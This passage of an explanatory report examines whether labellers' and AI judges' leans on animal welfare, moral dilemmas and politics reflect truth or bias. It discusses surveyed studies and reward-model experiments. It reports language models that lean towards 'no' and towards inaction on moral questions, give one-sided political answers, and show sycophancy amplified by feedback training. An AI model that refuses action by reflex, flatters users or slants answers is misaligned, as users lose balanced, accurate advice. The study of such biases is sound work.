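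Across 490 questions, the surprisingly popular rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge, where most people predicted fairly even votes.

The questions about art prices come closest to a panel that leans. Art professionals and laypeople guessed whether works were worth more than $30,000. Expensive works are rare, so a person has good reason to guess low about an unfamiliar work. But when everyone does so, the vote counts the same background knowledge once per person, as with the five judges earlier who each apply the prior. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of guessing high, but the professionals' majority vote was high only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high verdict from half to about a quarter.

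Prelec and colleagues recommend the rule for questions whose answers nobody can verify, including some in law, history and public policy. It might help with the farm-animal pairs when a minority knows a relevant fact, such as that a chick's beak contains nerves. It is harder to justify for judging how much the chick's pain matters. The rule works because an answer gets more votes if it is true than it would if it were false. Whether Harrisburg is the capital affects what people learn from teachers and maps, but nobody has shown that independent moral facts similarly affect how people vote.

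Without that link, an answer may be surprisingly popular only because people misjudge one another. Suppose 5% of a group think the earth is flat and expect 10% to agree, while the other 95% expect only 2% to think so. The average prediction is 2.4%, which is below the actual 5%, so the flat earth is surprisingly popular. If labellers underestimated how many of their colleagues cared about hens, the rule would favour the higher-weight answer for the same reason. Prelec and colleagues also acknowledge that even ideal voters can reach only the answer that best fits their evidence, and that evidence may be misleading.

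### Separating values from mistakes

Even complete knowledge of how a labeller behaves wouldn't show what she values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function, which represents what she values, and a planner, which turns her values into actions and contains all her errors. The paper's first theorem is that even if an observer knows what she would do in every situation, any reward function fits her behaviour, given a suitable planner.

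They show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some very simple explanations are absurd. The labeller might value whatever she chooses and never make a mistake, want the reverse of everything she chooses and always get it wrong, or value nothing and just behave this way. Each explanation needs little more than a description of her behaviour and a short rule, whereas a realistic account has to describe her values and her many particular biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to specify why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

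We also can't use simplicity to tell a realistic account from its exact opposite. If we reverse both the person's values and how her planner responds to them, her behaviour stays the same and the account gets only slightly longer. In their poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards will probably win. Or she may make the same call because she wants to flatter him by losing, and has inferred from his confident manner that he has the better hand.

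These results assume that simplicity is measured in a reasonable programming language, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture, with informal arguments, that realistic accounts are more complex than the absurd ones. But the company's problem doesn't depend on the absurd accounts, because a labeller may choose the higher-weight answer for either of two ordinary reasons: she cares about hens, or vivid writing sways her.

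People still judge one another's values and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. We don't learn these from observing behaviour alone. Knowing a labeller's values also wouldn't settle which answer is better, unless "better" means better by her values. On the other readings of "better", the company would still have to ask whether her values were right.

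### Assumptions that would help

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can learn if she knows what form the bias takes. They study a user who repeatedly chooses among several options and learns which ones succeed. The observer sees only the choices. Suppose the user mistakes half of her failures for successes. An option that succeeds 40% of the time will seem to her to succeed 70% of the time, and she will choose just like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 70% of the time. They prove that the observer can never tell these two users apart by watching longer.

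An observer who can intervene may do better if the user has a confirmation bias, meaning that she discounts bad news about options she already rates highly. The observer makes a favoured option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with this bias and a strong enough prior belief keeps choosing it. The test can miss biases that don't depend on what the user believes. Someone who only mistakes successes for failures sees a run of failures just as an unbiased user does. The test also requires failures that ought to change anyone's mind. If a company showed a labeller evidence that caged hens are content and her labels didn't change, it would have to judge the evidence before it could call her biased.

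Another approach assumes that most judges are reliable. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) learns scores for the options and a level of trust in each expert. The mirror problem arises here too, because reversing all the scores and trust levels leaves the predicted labels unchanged, and the method relies on a reliable majority to choose the right version. That is reasonable when a few experts are careless or malicious, but it begs the question when the worry is that most people give animals too little or too much weight.

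The company could instead assume limits on how often its labellers err. Chen and colleagues show that if $h$ is at least $a$, and the labellers choose B at least a share $b$ of the time when B is better, then

$$\frac{0.70 + b - 1}{b} \le \pi \le \frac{0.70}{a}$$

with any result below 0 or above 1 cut off there. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.8, A is better in between 625 and 875 of the 1,000 pairs. That excludes a true count of 500 but not one of 700 or 850, so the company would know that A was usually better and still not know whether its labellers leaned too far. The bounds hold however much the labellers' errors depend on one another.

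To justify such limits, the company needs some pairs with known answers. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that researchers with many imperfect AI judges and a few known answers usually do better to use those answers to correct the whole panel than to discard its less accurate members. If "better" in the company's pairs refers to a population's considered preferences, the representative group described earlier could supply the answers. If it refers to facts independent of anyone's attitudes, the company needs evidence from outside the labels.

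## What further evidence separates tracking from distortion?

A company needs evidence other than more labels to tell whether its labellers' lean tracks the truth. It can change the questions, look for the cause of the lean, or test whether the lean changes when the labellers know more. Each approach can expose some distortions, but none can prove that a lean is the right size.

### Change something irrelevant

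If a detail has no bearing on which answer is better, a judge whose verdict changes with it must be wrong at least once. We can know this without knowing which verdict is right.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) applied this test to moral advice. Several language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all of which now have successors. In the 13 dilemmas that set the greater good against a moral rule, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did.

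In two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the questions without changing the choice. Most models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice depended on which option the question named. The third study used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the average gap between "yes" and "no" as 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

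A tendency to answer "no" is easy to confuse with a preference for doing nothing. Suppose a farmer asks a chat assistant about moving her hens out of cages. To tell the tendency from the preference, we can vary both what will happen if she does nothing and which option her question names.

| If the farmer does nothing | Her question | Adviser who always says "no" | Adviser who always favours doing nothing | Adviser who always wants the hens out |
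|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hens stay in cages | Should I move them out? | No (caged) | No (caged) | Yes (out) |
| The hens stay in cages | Should I leave them in? | No (out) | Yes (caged) | No (out) |
| The hens move out | Should I cancel the move? | No (out) | No (out) | No (out) |
| The hens move out | Should I let the move go ahead? | No (caged) | Yes (out) | Yes (out) |

The adviser who always says "no" is plainly making an error, because the farmer faces the same choice in the first two rows but gets opposite recommendations. An adviser who thought the two options equally good could answer either way, but would have no reason to keep saying "no".

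The adviser who favours doing nothing gives different advice only when the default changes, and many people think the default matters. Deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even if they lead to better results, often think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, usually disagree. So we can't call a preference for inaction an error without taking a side in moral theory.

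That defence doesn't explain everything the models did, though. Dolan reports that they favoured inaction whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. 404 Media also reports results from questions about helping others, such as whether to quit a job that you hate but that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it didn't. A rule against causing harm doesn't explain a difference that large.

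Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer. In the first version, a friend will put it down if the driver asks, and in the second, he will do so unless the driver stops him. A model showed what they call omission bias if it answered "no" in both versions, which the models did in 6% to 55% of pairs. Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed, and this raised the average rate to about 30%, compared with 17% for a random selection.

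Another problem with the measure used by Lee and colleagues is that "no" always meant doing nothing. The same is true in the first and third rows of the table, where the adviser who always says "no" gives the same answers as the one who always favours doing nothing. Some of what Lee and colleagues measured may therefore be a preference for the word "no" rather than for inaction. They don't claim that either action or inaction is morally superior.

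Reducing one lean can also strengthen the opposite one. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of omission bias, at 6%, but in 23% of pairs it recommended intervening in both versions. Llama 3.1 70B showed more omission bias, at 11%, but it favoured the same outcome in both versions in 84% of pairs, compared with Gemini's 71%.

A judge who fails this kind of test may still have a settled view. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 dilemmas to ten newer models about 1.35 million times, varying the wording, the order of the options and their labels. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered without reasoning first, switching between "approve" and "oppose" shifted its verdicts by 0.91, where 1 is the largest possible shift. The words "yes" and "no" accounted for 0.70 of this and the order of the options for 0.21. But when Huang let the models answer in their own words and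 had another model classify the decisions, the results typically had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' numerical ratings of the same options. A company whose judges fail should try asking the question differently before it discards their judgements.

Passing the usual check is weak evidence of accuracy. GPT-5.6-Luna, without reasoning, passed with a shift of only 0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, it strongly favoured whichever label affirmed the statement in the question, with a pull of 0.42. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, likewise found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' moral judgements, so a judge who passes with one set of labels could fail with another. Huang's models were also most easily swayed when they were nearly undecided, so a check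 that used only easy dilemmas would find little effect.

A judge could pass every such check and still be consistently wrong. For example, a labeller who always picked the answer recommending the cheapest eggs would never contradict herself.

### Reverse the proposal

Someone who opposes a change may have good reasons, or may just prefer things as they are. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. To distinguish this bias from good reasons, they propose asking what the person thinks of the opposite change.

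As evidence that status quo bias is common, Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose what they already had and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with the unreliable supply, 58.3% chose what they already had and 5.8% chose the more reliable service. Bostrom and Ord admit that bias is hard to prove from any one study, but they say that further experiments have ruled out many other explanations.

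Suppose a labeller thinks it would be bad to make farmers give each hen more space. We ask her whether less space would be better, and she says that would be bad too. She must then think the present amount is better than the amounts just above and below it. On a graph of how good the consequences are for each amount of space, the present amount would have to be at a peak, and most points aren't peaks. Bostrom and Ord conclude that she should explain why the present amount is at a peak. If she has no explanation, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. The suspicion is weaker for large changes, because a wide range of amounts is more likely to contain a peak.

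Their own example is a safe method of raising human intelligence. Many people think the consequences would be bad, but hardly anyone wants to lower intelligence. Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations an opponent could give:

- Evolution may have already found the best level.
- The cost of adjusting to a change may exceed the benefit.
- The change may risk a large loss for a small gain.
- We may have no moral reason to create people with better lives, only to benefit people who will exist anyway.

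They reject all four explanations in the case of intelligence but accept that such explanations sometimes work. For example, evolution probably did find a good ratio of heart size to body size, and making everyone four inches taller would mean altering clothes and buildings for no obvious benefit. The labeller could say that regulators chose the present space for hens after weighing animal welfare against cost, which would be a good explanation if they weighed them well.

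Bostrom and Ord also offer a double reversal test, which they think takes all these explanations into account. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to make everyone less intelligent, and a safe, permanent gene therapy would exactly offset it. Most of us would accept the therapy. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were before it came. Adding more poison to prevent this seems absurd. Letting the poison disappear has the same result as using the therapy when there was never any poison. Bostrom and Ord conclude that anyone who would accept the therapy and refuse the new poison has a strong reason to favour the therapy even without the poison.

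This argument can fail when the first step is expensive. Suppose farmers switch to a larger breed of hen, which leaves each bird with less room, and enlarging the cages costs $5 a hen. If restoring the lost room is worth $6, they should do it. If they later return to the smaller breed, the birds will have more room than they had originally, and suppose this extra room is worth $3. Nobody should then pay to shrink the cages, but spending $5 at the start to gain $3 would not have been worthwhile. A person could therefore support the enlargement, oppose the shrinking and reject bigger cages today, all without status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord avoid this problem by stipulating that the therapy is affordable, but most real reforms have costs that people can't recover.

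Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, disputes the assumption that favouring the status quo is always irrational. He argues that subjective theories, on which a preference's rationality depends on the person's own attitudes, can't plausibly condemn status quo bias. On objective theories, some preferences are appropriate whatever the person's attitudes. Nebel argues that one such theory, on which it is rational to favour existing valuable things, may justify the bias. For example, many people would refuse to destroy an old painting to make room for a slightly better new one. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, compares three ways to justify this refusal and finds problems with two of them that he thinks the third can solve.

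If Nebel is right, someone can fail the reversal test because she correctly sees value in what exists. This could justify a labeller who wants to preserve a traditional breed of hen even if breeders could replace it with a somewhat better one. It gives less support to a labeller who defends the legal minimum space, since a number in a regulation isn't valuable in the same way. Nor does it seem to justify the choices people made in another experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, in which they imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose how to invest it. An option became much more popular when people were told that much of the money was already invested in it. People are unlikely to cherish imaginary shares, though they may have assumed that the great-uncle had invested wisely.

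People can also pass the test and still be wrong. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement partly because he thinks parents should be open to children they haven't designed. He seems to believe that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like, so Bostrom and Ord accept that his view may pass. A labeller who thinks hens have too much room also passes.

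### Trace the cause

Knowing where a lean came from helps distinguish tracking from distortion, because a distortion comes from something unrelated to the target. Researchers can often find the source by changing one possible cause and keeping everything else the same.

Christian and colleagues did this with the reward models that favour different words depending on whether developers built them on Llama or Gemma. Psychologists call the two groups of words agency (individual goals) and communion (relationships). The two families' average rankings of these words differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If the rankings followed bell curves, a random ranking from the family that favoured a group of words would be higher than one from the other family about 61% of the time.

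Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B already showed the same difference before any reward training, in the probabilities they gave the two groups of words. It appeared both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the earlier versions trained only to predict text. In all 21 comparisons between Llama and Gemma models of various sizes, the Llama model favoured "Freedom" relative to "Love" more than the Gemma model did. The gap mostly grew with model size.

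Christian and colleagues tested whether preference labels would remove the difference by training their own reward models from the two small instruction-following models, using the same settings for both. One pair learned from about 77,000 preferences in a collection called Skywork. The researchers saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps and had it score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four copies and stopped changing about a third of the way through training, without closing. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based one raised its scores for "families" and lowered them for "accuracy".

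They then trained further pairs on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 preferences from a different collection. The choice of collection made little difference, but more preferences narrowed the gap, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 or more. That may not be enough for other base models. When they added reward models built on Qwen, a third family, 100,000 preferences did not close the gap with either Llama or Gemma. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preferences. That team used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate language, which may also have preserved its lean.

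If the labellers had a settled ranking of "love" and "freedom", reward models that rank them differently can't both match it, but the experiments don't show which model departs from it. The two models in the Skywork experiment became more alike during training, which is evidence of what the labellers preferred but not of whether they were right.

A comparison between two families also can't reveal an error they share. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, and the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33. Both families put more communion words than agency words at the top, so swapping one base model for the other won't expose that lean if it is a mistake. A company that found no difference after changing base models also couldn't conclude that its reward model's lean came from the labels, because both base models might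 have learned the lean from similar text.

Cheung and colleagues traced two leans to a different stage of training. They compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found that the one tuned as a chatbot leaned towards "no" and towards inaction. Dolan reports that neither the version without this tuning nor Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, did so. The chatbot tuning therefore seems to have introduced both leans.

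Knowing this helps developers correct the pull towards "no", which is an error wherever it came from, but it doesn't settle whether the preference for inaction is an error. Tuning may have rewarded bland answers, which would make the preference a distortion. But the people who chose the answers may have reasonably believed that a chatbot should hesitate before telling a stranger to do something drastic. We need some view of what makes an answer better to decide whether a cause is related to the target, so tracing causes still requires us to rely on our own values.

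### Give judges more information and time

If the labellers' lean disappeared once they had studied the question properly, it would probably have come from haste or ignorance.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, which tests this on a random sample of the public. The organisers survey the participants, give them briefing materials that people on different sides have checked, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 registered American voters together for a long weekend in an event called America in One Room. A control group that didn't attend answered the same questions.

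Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from about 80% to about 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from about 60% to about 20%. These shifts went in opposite political directions, so the organisers clearly weren't just pushing everyone to the left, and the control group helps to rule out that week's news as the explanation. But the participants received information, thought about it and met people they disagreed with, all in the same few days, so we can't tell from the overall change how much each of these contributed. Some people may have changed their answers because they had learned something, and others because they now liked someone on the other side.

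A cheaper method is to estimate what people would think if they knew more. Researchers survey people's opinions, knowledge and backgrounds, then use the answers of well-informed people to predict how others with the same background would answer if they were equally informed. The political scientist Larry Bartels did this in 1996 for six American presidential elections. He estimated that full information would have changed the probability that a typical voter chose a given candidate by about ten percentage points. Many of these changes cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have done with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better.

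These estimates depend on comparing the right people. Suppose 100 labellers know a lot about hens and 100 know little. People who give to animal charities choose the higher-weight answer 90% of the time and other people choose it 60% of the time, however much they know. If 80 of the knowledgeable labellers are donors but only 20 of the others are, the lean will seem to grow with knowledge:

| | Donors | Non-donors | Share choosing the higher-weight answer |
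|---|---|---|---|
| Know a lot about hens | 80 | 20 | 84% |
| Know little about hens | 20 | 80 | 66% |

Comparing donors with donors and non-donors with non-donors would show that knowledge makes no difference here. But the company can only adjust for what it has measured, and caring about animals may lead people to learn about hens in ways that no survey records. A deliberative poll has an advantage because the organisers give the information to people who didn't seek it out.

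Suppose the company runs such a poll and the labellers' lean grows. This is evidence that the lean is correct only if a correct lean would have been more likely to grow than a mistaken one. Suppose a balanced briefing would move labellers towards the higher-weight answer 80% of the time if that answer is better, and 40% of the time if it isn't. If the odds that the answer is better were even before the poll, they are now two to one, or 67%. But if an animal charity wrote the briefing, and it would have moved labellers 90% of the time in either case, the odds don't change. A briefing can push readers in one direction without containing anything false, for example by accurately describing broken bones in caged hens but leaving out the injuries hens suffer in open barns.

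The strength of the evidence also depends on what "better" means. A deliberative poll comes close to measuring a population's considered preferences directly. To treat it as evidence of independent moral facts, we have to assume that learning about hens makes people better at judging how much their suffering matters. That is plausible when people disagree about what hens feel, but less so when they agree about that and still disagree about how much it should count against the price of food.

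The closest equivalent for an AI judge may be more time to reason before it answers. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* compares how two older OpenAI models answered when asked 1,000 times each whether to divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save several. GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, said yes 99.2% of the time. When asked whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, GPT-4o never said yes, and o1-mini said yes 40.1% of the time.

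The result doesn't establish that reflection favours sacrificing one person to save more, because the two models differ in other ways and a pull towards "yes" could explain part of it. Huang compared models with themselves at different levels of reasoning. For Claude Opus 5, at least, reasoning as much as possible made its ratings more consistent but moved its views on the dilemmas by only 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1.

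### Score the same judges where an answer key exists

The company can also test its judges on related questions that have known answers. If they do badly on those, it has less reason to trust them on the pairs about hens.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, show why such a check is worth adding to the others. They trained a small Gemma model to argue about 156 dilemmas taken from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments at a time, compared them in pairs and received a reward for the ones it judged best. It improved by the test of changing something irrelevant, since the share of verdicts that changed when the options swapped places fell from 14.3% to 6.6% on a separate set of ambiguous dilemmas.

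The researchers also asked the model to pick the moral of each of 709 traditional fables from five options. Its accuracy fell from 56.5% before the training to 53.4% after it. In everyday disputes, it sided with the person telling the story in 44.0% of cases, about as often as before (45.3%). The training had rewarded words such as "must" and "should", and the model had learned to sound confident. The drop in accuracy is small, and recognising the accepted moral of a fable is a different skill from resolving a dilemma. Still, if the researchers had checked only for consistency, they would have concluded that the model had become a better judge.

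For the farm-animal pairs, the best nearby questions are probably factual ones, such as whether a caged hen can spread her wings or how often barn hens break bones. Suppose the labellers answer 100 of these and get 30 wrong. If 27 of those mistakes exaggerate the harm to animals, and the questions give as many chances to understate it, the labellers' beliefs are distorted in the same direction as their lean. The company could tell them the correct answers and have them judge the pairs again. If their count fell from 700 to 620, at least 80 of the original labels probably depended on factual mistakes.

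A high score on the factual questions wouldn't show that a judge's remaining lean was right. A vet who works for an egg producer might answer every question correctly and give a hen's pain almost no weight, and an equally knowledgeable campaigner might give it far too much. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* suggests deciding which cognitive biases to keep in a language model by how well they perform in the world. That rule is sensible for estimating how many hens break bones, because someone can check the estimate against a count. We have no such check on how much a broken bone matters, so a judge's factual score helps with that question only if the habits that make her right about the facts also make her right about how much the injury matters.

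## Does training a model on facts make it lean politically?

It did in one experiment. Researchers trained reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, and most of these models then scored left-leaning political opinions higher than right-leaning ones. The experiment can't show why this happened, and it gives no reason to think the favoured values are correct.

### The experiment

Language models often lean left after developers tune them as assistants. The tuning usually aims to make a model helpful, harmless and truthful at once, so it is hard to tell which aim causes the lean. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies truthfulness separately.

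The study first tested three existing reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary preference labels. All three scored left-leaning statements higher on average than right-leaning ones. The lean was stronger in the larger models, but these also had different training data, so size may not be the reason.

They then trained their own reward models, starting from three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. The smallest had 160 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the largest had 6.9 billion. Each learned to score true statements above false ones, using one of four collections:

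- FEVER, which contains claims about people, films and other subjects from Wikipedia.
- SciQ, which contains science questions.
- TruthfulQA, whose authors wrote its questions to draw false answers out of language models.
- A set of 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that the researchers had GPT-4 and Gemini write.

For the political test, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and similar in style and length. They trained models of three sizes on four collections of data, running each of the 12 combinations five times on different random selections of the data. Left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the gap was usually wider in the larger models.

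If each combination were like a coin toss, at least 11 of 12 would lean left only about 0.3% of the time. But the 12 results aren't independent. Every model came from the Pythia family and scored the same political statements, so a quirk in the models or the statements could have shifted all the results in the same direction.

The lean also varied by topic. Fulay and colleagues estimated the gap between the two sides for each topic, and some of their results appear below. Negative numbers mean left-leaning statements scored higher. The two kinds of reward model may use different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

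| Topic | Trained on facts | Trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labor unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Animal rights | −0.01 | −1.36 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

On animal rights, the topic closest to the farm-animal pairs, the reward models trained on preferences leaned left almost as strongly as on climate change, while those trained on facts hardly leaned. So learning facts about films and physics doesn't seem to produce a lean like the labellers', though that doesn't mean the labellers are wrong.

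### Rival explanations

Political content in the training facts can't explain much of the lean, because Fulay and colleagues removed the political material they found before training the models. They searched for political keywords and read the matching examples. About 2% of TruthfulQA had some political content, as did less than 1% of each of the other collections, including 35 SciQ examples about climate change.

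Another possibility is that more of the left-leaning statements in the test are true than of the right-leaning ones. A model that had learned to recognise truth would then lean left, and its lean would track the truth. Hagendorff (2025) favours an explanation of this kind in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*. He cites the experiment and suggests that truthful models lean left because they accept the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate and public health.

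The results by topic don't fit this explanation well. The models trained on facts leaned left more than three times as far on labor unions as on climate change, though there is no comparable scientific consensus about unions. They leaned right on taxation and the death penalty. True claims may still account for part of the lean. The experiment can't rule this out, because nobody recorded which political statements were factually correct.

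The lean could also come from the text Pythia learned from before this training. Perhaps careful, factual writing on the internet tends to come from people with left-leaning views. Training a model to favour factual statements might then raise its scores for anything that sounds like those writers, whether or not it is true.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined a sample of The Pile, the collection of text used to train Pythia. They had two language models classify each document, and found 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The ratio may be an underestimate, because on test articles their method missed more left-leaning texts than right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the training data of three model families also correlated at 0.88 with the positions the models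 took. This makes it plausible that pretraining influenced the models' positions, but the study doesn't show whether the left-leaning documents were more factual, as they would have to be if training on facts caused the lean.

Finally, the models may have learned to respond to wording rather than truth. Some false statements in FEVER are oddly absolute, such as the claims that the sprinter Usain Bolt is "incapable of competing in sports" and that a film has "only ever had women actresses". A model could learn to give low scores to statements with words such as "only", which would lower its score for a right-leaning statement in the political test that marriage should only be between a man and a woman.

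To check for this, Fulay and colleagues trained a much simpler program, which could use only single words and runs of two or three words, on the same collections. On the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, its lean resembled that of the reward models, so wording may well explain the result there. On the other three collections, its lean showed no clear relation to theirs, so simple word patterns are unlikely to explain most of the lean. But a reward model can also pick up subtler things, such as a dismissive tone, or it might learn to spot nonsense. One SciQ falsehood replaces "thermal energy" with "protective energy" in a sentence about a warm cola melting ice, and a model could reject that without knowing any physics.

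The political statements could have artefacts too. When the researchers had a small Google model classify them, it rated the left-leaning statements 81% likely to be liberal on average, but the right-leaning ones only 65% likely to be conservative. GPT-3.5 may have written the right-leaning statements less distinctively, or the Google model may have been worse at recognising them.

Training the same Pythia models to prefer the false statements would be a useful further test. If they then leaned right, the original lean would have come from some difference between the true and false statements, though that difference could be stylistic. If they still leaned left, training on truth wouldn't be the cause. Fulay and colleagues didn't compare truth with any other training goal, and they call the source of the lean an open question.

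### Why a high score doesn't make a value claim true

Two pairs of statements from the political test show what the scores could and couldn't measure. In the first, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs and make the future more sustainable. The right-leaning one is that government subsidies for clean energy distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. These are largely factual claims. Economists can count jobs and study prices, although "waste" is partly a judgement about what the money ought to buy. Both statements could also be true, since a subsidy can both create jobs and distort a market.

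The other pair is about paid family leave. The left-leaning statement is that it "should be mandated by law", and the right-leaning one is that it should be "voluntary and determined by employers". Economists could find out how many parents would take the leave and what it would cost small firms. People who agreed about both could still disagree about whether the law should force employers to offer it.

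Suppose a set of 100 pairs of statements has 40 about facts and 60 about values, and the left-leaning statement is the accurate one in 30 of the factual pairs. A reward model that got every factual pair right would favour the left in 30 of them and the right in 10. If it split the value pairs evenly, it would favour the left in 60 of the 100 pairs, and its lean would come entirely from the facts. If it favoured the left in 45 of the value pairs, the total would be 75, and the facts would not justify the extra 15.

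A high score, like the result of a deliberative poll, is evidence for a claim only if that score would have been less likely had the claim been false. Suppose it is a moral fact that the law should require family leave, and a model trained on facts gives that statement a high score. If the moral fact were the opposite, the training data would be the same, because Usain Bolt would still be a sprinter and warm cola would still melt ice. Unless moral facts influence what people write, the text Pythia learned from would also be the same, so the model would give the statement the same score.

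The scores of the preference-trained models are at least evidence of what the labellers chose. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls a tilt in such a model a "statistical footprint" of people's feedback. The strong lean on animal rights may come from this feedback, though some of it could come from the base models, as with Llama and Gemma.

### Newer measurements

Later researchers have mostly measured finished chatbots and existing reward models. Their results are evidence about how far models lean and whether size matters, but not about whether training on facts causes the lean.

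The evidence on whether larger models lean further left is mixed. In *Large Means Left* (2025), Exler, Schutera and colleagues gave language models the Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that compares a German voter's views with the positions of the parties. The models leaned towards left-wing parties, and larger models leaned further. The language of the questions also affected the answers. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that size made little difference among open models tuned to follow instructions. That tuning moved models left, while base models were close to neutral overall.

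That near-neutrality is compatible with Ceron and colleagues' finding that most base models already reflect the positions in their training data. A model could lean left on the environment and right on crime, matching its data on each issue, and still average out near zero.

Reward models can also look quite different when the baseline changes. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven of them with 60 groups of Americans on 493 opinion-survey questions. One of the seven was UltraRM, which had leaned left in Fulay and colleagues' test. Elle had each model score every possible answer, turned the scores into percentages and compared these with each group's answers. The models best matched people from the South with less formal education, and matched people with more extreme political views less well. This may be because a model that gives every answer a similar score will resemble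 whichever group is most divided. Such a model could still slightly but consistently favour the left when comparing two statements.

In June 2026 the Washington Post put more than two dozen political questions to several chatbots. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer, while Google's Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab built to have conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

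According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the Post limited answers to 30 words. This limit probably affected these figures, because it is hard to set out two sides of an argument about immigration in so few words. The test therefore partly measured what a chatbot leaves out when it has no room. The Post also classified arguments as left or right, which doesn't show whether they were accurate.

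Harrison (2025) describes a study by the Stanford economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors that asked users about popular models. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant, which makes it less likely that conservatives are imagining it. But both groups could also see a slant in correct answers, if those answers favoured one side.

### Three definitions of political bias

OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government have each adopted a definition of political bias, and each definition handles facts differently.

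OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) is mainly about how a chatbot talks. It lists five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's political stance, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason to discuss politics. OpenAI tested its models with about 500 questions covering 100 topics, each worded five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, and the liberal ones had a larger effect than the conservative ones.

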